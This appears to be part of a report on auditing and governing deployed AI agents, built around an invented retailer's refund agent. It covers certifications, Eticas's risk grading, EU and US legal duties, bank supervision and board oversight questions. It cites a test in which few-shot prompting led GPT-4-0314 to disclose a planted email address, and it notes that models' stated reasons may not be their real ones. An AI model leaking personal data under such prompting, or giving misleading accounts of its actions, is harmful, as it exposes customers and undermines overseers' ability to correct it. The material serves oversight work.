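A company that reports its own incidents also decides how hard to look for them. Boards, customers and regulators can get a more independent view from an outside reviewer. But some reviewers mostly read documents while others test the agent, and a certificate on a supplier's website doesn't always show which kind of review was done.

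### What an outside reviewer can establish

Suppose an auditor examines the $200 cap on the invented retailer's refund agent. She can confirm within an hour that a policy describes the cap, and within a day that the payment system currently enforces it. To judge whether it worked all year, she needs the test results, the blocked payments and every change to the setting. To find out whether the cap reduced losses, she would have to estimate what the retailer would have lost without it, which ordinary audits don't attempt.

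ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must explain which it applies and why. A certification body reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records. It returns for a shorter visit each year until the certificate expires after three years. The certificate is good evidence that an organisation has a routine for managing AI, but it doesn't show that a specific control works, such as a $200 limit on the refunds an agent can pay.

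AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insuring them. Its requirements cover data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification lasts a year and includes a review of policies and technical tests of the agent, which the firm must repeat at least quarterly. Certification comes much closer to answering the retailer's questions, though the tests still cover only the agent and settings that the firm submitted.

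Accountants have a longer-established way to report on controls. A SOC 2 report covers a service company's controls. A Type 1 opinion assesses their design on one date. A Type 2 opinion also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and the report lists the auditor's tests and any failures. The auditor usually tests a sample. If a control worked on all of 25 randomly chosen days, it could still have failed on about one day in nine over the whole period. The report also lists controls that the customer has to run itself, and the retailer should read that list before assuming that its supplier handles them.

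In a working draft, Hsu and colleagues propose a standard description of what a bank's agent may do, with three grades of evidence to support it. The bank first asserts the description from its own records, then tests the agent in the setting where it runs, and finally has a qualified outsider run the same tests. Each description applies to one deployment, including its model version, tools, logins and owner, and a material change can void it. A supplier's certificate can contribute evidence but can't replace this assessment of the deployment, because the same product is far riskier with a login that lets it move money than with one that only lets it read files.

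| Review | Documents exist | Controls are in place | Controls worked over a period | Outcomes improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes | Mainly the management routine, by sampling | Partly, through yearly visits | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Yes | Yes, with tests of the agent | Partly, through quarterly tests | No |
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Yes | Yes, on one date | No | No |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the controls and period it covers | No |
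| Outside verification proposed by Hsu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with tests of the agent in its own setting | No, it describes one configuration at one time | No |

The firm under review normally pays the reviewer and has a lot of influence over the scope. If the retailer can afford only one review, it should ask an auditor to test five or six of the refund agent's controls over six months. The board would learn more from that than from a certificate for the whole company.

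### How an audit turns a risk into a grade

To test an agent, someone must decide what counts as a bad result. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, show how their audit firm, Eticas, makes that decision for leaks of personal information. They note that at least 74 lists of AI risks exist and that almost none explain how to turn a named risk into a test.

Eticas's example uses published results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. Testers put an email address into the model's context and counted how often it appeared in the output. The model disclosed the address in 0 percent of trials when it wasn't prompted to misbehave, 51 percent after it was given one example of a model disclosing such an address, and 84 percent after three. Eticas converts each rate into a severity score from 0 to 5, and any rate of 60 percent or more scores 5. Eticas bases the grade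 on the model's worst result, so GPT-4-0314 gets an E, the lowest grade.

Reporting only the average of the three rates, 45 percent, would hide the most useful finding, which is that the model's protection works only against people who don't try very hard. A retailer should ask an auditor for the worst result and the conditions that produced it. It should also ask where the severity levels came from, because Eticas describes its own as a first attempt and keeps most of the others private.

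The auditor's list of untested risks matters just as much. Eticas lists leaks of one customer's information to another, but had no test for them when it ran this example. Such a leak is among the most serious things the refund agent could do. Eticas leaves that result visibly blank, whereas a less careful report might grade "privacy" without mentioning the gap. Even a complete set of tests can cover only known failures, and Reid and colleagues caution that researchers often have no consensus on how to describe a single agent's failures or gauge how often they happen.

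### Legal duties as of December 2026

The rules that get the most attention mostly apply to companies that develop powerful models, while the organisation deploying the refund agent has to comply with older laws.

| Rule | Who it binds | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversight, monitoring, logs and suspension when risks appear | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
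| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | Following the rules and being able to show it | Now |
| Illinois audit law | Large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones | An independent audit every year | From 2028 |
| California's register of AI auditors | Concerns auditors; a register doesn't itself oblige a deployer to hire one | Gives firms a place to look for an auditor | Check its status before relying on it |
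| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody legally; six technology companies signed it | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out duties for deployers. According to the summary in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, ensure the quality of its input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. Most of these are duties to take care, so the deployer must have a monitoring system but does not have to guarantee that nobody will be harmed.

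These duties were meant to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. They now begin in December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that pays ordinary refunds almost certainly falls outside both groups. If the retailer uses another agent to rank job applicants in Europe, it should start preparing that agent for the duties now.

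The GDPR already applies to the refund agent if the retailer serves customers in the European Union, because the agent reads their names and addresses. Regulators have been unsympathetic to the argument that the software acted by itself. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority held that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

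Reed and colleagues add that duties that look absolute are often less strict in practice. Regulators publish guidance, tend to be lenient with organisations that follow it, and find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. In effect, the duty is close to one of due diligence. Good records of tests and quick corrections may reduce a penalty, although they don't help the customer whose address the agent disclosed.

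The Illinois audits and the White House accord could eventually help deployers if developers publish or share what their auditors find. But those auditors won't check whether the retailer's $200 cap works.

### What US banks have to use instead

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, excludes agents in a footnote and tells banks to rely on their own risk management and governance instead. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, repeated this on 1 May.

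Banks shouldn't read the exclusion as permission. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it does cover, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly. Citing the footnote that contains the exclusion would presumably do little to help a bank whose agent moved customers' money without proper limits.

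In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners rather than banks. It covers how to examine generative and agentic AI, which the federal government now calls "super intelligence". According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it or to adopt a separate risk appetite for AI.

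The framework has 16 components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It ranks uses of AI by what the system can do and how much harm it could cause, not by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Examiners may ask whether reviewers have the expertise, information, capacity and authority to stop an action.

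Two points in the OCC's framework would be useful to any deployer. The OCC wants banks to consider systems that keep running while doing the wrong thing, as well as systems that stop. For example, a continuity plan that covers only outages won't help if a refund agent pays the wrong customers all weekend. The framework also covers suppliers' suppliers. A bank may buy ordinary software without realising that it relies on another company's model. The bank is still accountable if that model fails, even though it has no contract with that company.

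According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if the system later changes. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and having procedures to reverse harmful ones.

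Examiners seem to have been asking such questions before the framework appeared. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 13 October, cites unnamed sources who said three US regulators were asking banks what limits they put on their agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can trace the agents' decisions and how it can shut them down. A bank that had already given each agent an owner, a list of limits and a tested shutdown method could answer quickly.

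### Whether governance changes outcomes

Many surveys ask executives how mature their governance is, and some compare the answers with the same executives' ratings of their AI projects. An optimistic executive will rate both highly, so the ratings can be correlated even if neither governance nor project success affects the other. Executives' confidence can also be a poor guide to how good their governance is. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, at least half the respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents but had recently found ones they didn't know about.

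Regulators get better evidence by reading the actual documents. Reed and colleagues cite the first-year review by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, of the risk assessments that online services are legally required to carry out. Many services left out important information about governance and didn't clearly identify who was responsible for the assessment. This suggests that a legal duty alone doesn't produce even good documentation.

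Neither kind of evidence shows whether governance prevents harm. Nobody seems to have compared the number of incidents in similar organisations with and without these arrangements for agents, so the best available evidence comes from other fields.

#### Risk functions in banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength and independence of the risk functions at roughly 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. The scores were based on facts such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

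The score came from facts outsiders could check, so it is much better evidence than a survey. But no one assigned strong risk functions to banks at random. A cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, in which case hiring a risk officer wouldn't make a reckless bank safe. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to adjust for this statistically, but such adjustments are never complete.

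For agents, the study supports giving the head of risk enough standing to challenge the product manager. It provides much less evidence on whether any particular control works. Problems in bank lending also develop over years, while the refund agent can send thousands of payments before a committee meets.

#### Surgical checklists

The surgical safety checklist more closely resembles a process control. Before an operation, the team stops to confirm the patient's identity, the surgical site, allergies and other basics. Researchers have studied it where hospitals introduced it with care and where a government required it.

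| Study | Design | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues (2009), *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* | Eight hospitals in eight countries, before and after; about 7,700 patients | Fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent | Fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent |
| Haugen and colleagues (2015), *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* | Randomised order of introduction in two Norwegian hospitals; about 4,500 operations | Fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent | Fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, which could be chance |
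| Urbach and colleagues (2014), *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* | 101 hospitals, three months before and after; about 216,000 operations | 3.86 percent before, 3.82 after | 0.71 percent before, 0.65 after, which could be chance |

The Norwegian study has the strongest design because it randomised when each surgical specialty started using the checklist. Its hospitals also trained their staff to use it. In Ontario, the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it for nearly every operation. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that the result was disappointing probably because staff weren't really using the checklist.

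A required checklist may still be useful despite the Ontario result. The data are consistent with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, and three months may be too short for people to change how they work. Still, the contrast with Norway is a warning for the retailer. If the refunds team leader reports that staff reviewed 100 percent of large claims, her figure is very like Ontario's compliance figures. The planted claims are better evidence because they show whether staff were paying attention.

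The checklist studies apply reasonably well to reviews, handovers and other work that people do around an agent, but not to the $200 cap, which doesn't depend on a team's willingness to use it.

#### A trial the retailer could run

The refund agent makes 19,000 payments a month, so the retailer can test a control sooner than hospitals, which need years to collect enough deaths to compare. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether showing the agent the warehouse's scan of each returned item prevents mistaken refunds. It can provide the scan for a random half of the claims and have staff check a sample from each half without knowing which is which. If the scan cuts mistakes from 2 percent to 1 percent, checking about 2,300 payments from each half gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Staff already check 1,000 payments a month, so these roughly 4,600 checks would take just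 under five months.

The retailer should use such trials only for new measures, because testing an existing control this way would mean switching off a protection that customers rely on. No practical trial would show whether a new filter prevents a rare harm, such as the agent disclosing one customer's address every two years. For rare harms, the board has to rely on tests of the control itself and on sound reasoning about what could get past it.

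### Formal compliance

Reed and colleagues make the most serious criticism of everything described so far. Governance usually requires an organisation to identify risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and correct them. An agent's behaviour is hard to predict, which undermines efforts to identify risks and design safeguards. It is also hard to explain afterwards, because a model's stated reasons for its actions may not be the real ones, and this undermines efforts to detect and correct failures. Governance could then become what Reed and colleagues call "formal compliance rather than a mechanism for substantive control".

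They think the AI Act's detailed procedures could make this worse. A regulator can check whether a firm ran its tests and completed its documents without judging whether either was any good. Compliance makes people safer only if the rule-makers correctly predicted which procedures would be needed.

Firms may also have a reason not to monitor their agents carefully, because monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a problem. A firm that barely monitors its agents can claim ignorance. One discovery can also reveal several breaches. If a European bank finds that its lending agent is biased, it may have breached financial rules, data protection law and equality law at once.

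Reed and colleagues think regulation should take more account of the companies that develop and adapt AI systems, because those companies know things that the deployer can't find out. Microsoft funded the research and would probably prefer some remedies to others, but the researchers don't argue for leaving suppliers alone.

They also accept that the organisation using an agent must remain the main responsible party, since it governs the setting in which the agent acts. They conclude that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions aren't enough, and that the organisation must also set technical limits on what the agent can do. Such limits answer much of their own criticism. The retailer can build a payment system that blocks a $900 claim without understanding why the model approved it. The criticism has more force where a control depends on predicting behaviour, such as a promise that the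 agent will treat customers fairly in conversations nobody has anticipated.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, give another reason to keep duties on organisations. Tools and surrounding software can add a lot to what a model can do, but rules about models assume that training mostly determines it. Google's Big Sleep, for instance, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw. A developer can't test every combination before releasing a model. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want rules for systems, organisations and agents to complement rules for models.

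The argument mainly concerns providers of powerful models and systems, but it extends to the retailer. A model that could only chat with customers can lose $66,500 over a weekend once the retailer connects it to a payment tool. The developer may never learn of that connection, so somebody inside the retailer has to know about it and have the authority to disconnect the tool.

General duties also make specific rules easier to follow when they arrive. In April, US banks had only been advised to rely on their own governance. Less than seven months later, the OCC's examiners had a list of specific things to check. A bank that had spent those months recording its agents' owners, limits and tests could use the records whatever the list contained, while a bank that had waited for detailed rules would have had to start from nothing. This is a good argument for basic organisational duties, but it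 isn't evidence that they reduce harm on their own.

### What a sceptical board member should ask to see

The retailer's audit committee can check whether governance works in practice or only on paper by asking for evidence that is hard to create after the fact. The committee should choose which dates and cases the evidence covers.

| Ask to see | Not enough | Much better |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody stopping the agent | The owner's name in the inventory | The on-call service manager stops it while you watch, without calling an engineer |
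| The cap working | A policy that describes a $200 cap | The live setting for every payment route, and the log of refused payments from a test with two accounts that share a card |
| Changes to the cap | A statement that only the finance director may raise it | Every change in the past year beside her signed decision |
| Tests on dates you choose | A summary marked "passed" | Daily results with the model version, including any missing days and what happened next |
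| Reviewers catching errors | The share of large claims reviewed, or the override rate | The numbers of planted claims caught and valid claims wrongly rejected |
| The month's losses | The product manager's estimate | A count by the financial controller's staff, with 50 refunds that you pick and someone else rechecks |
| Temporary permissions | A note that access to delivery addresses ends on 31 December | The login system on 1 January, showing that it has ended |
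| A failure from start to finish | A description of the incident procedure | The times of the first alert, the stop, the messages to customers and the restart, with the repaired control's test |
| Customers put right | The number of complaints closed | A list of customers whom the agent wrongly refused or underpaid, and the date each received the money |
| The supplier's assurance | A certificate | The full report, its scope, the failures it lists, the companies behind the supplier and the controls it leaves to the retailer |
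| Weak controls | A register with every entry marked green | The entries that have failed, are out of date or have never had a test, with a date for each repair |
| Governance changing a decision | Minutes showing that a committee met | A launch that somebody refused or delayed, or a limit that somebody lowered, against the wishes of the people running the agent |

A board member with only an hour should ask to see the agent stopped, and then ask for an example of a decision that governance changed. If the retailer can't name one, it is more likely that nobody has been able to say no than that every proposal was good.
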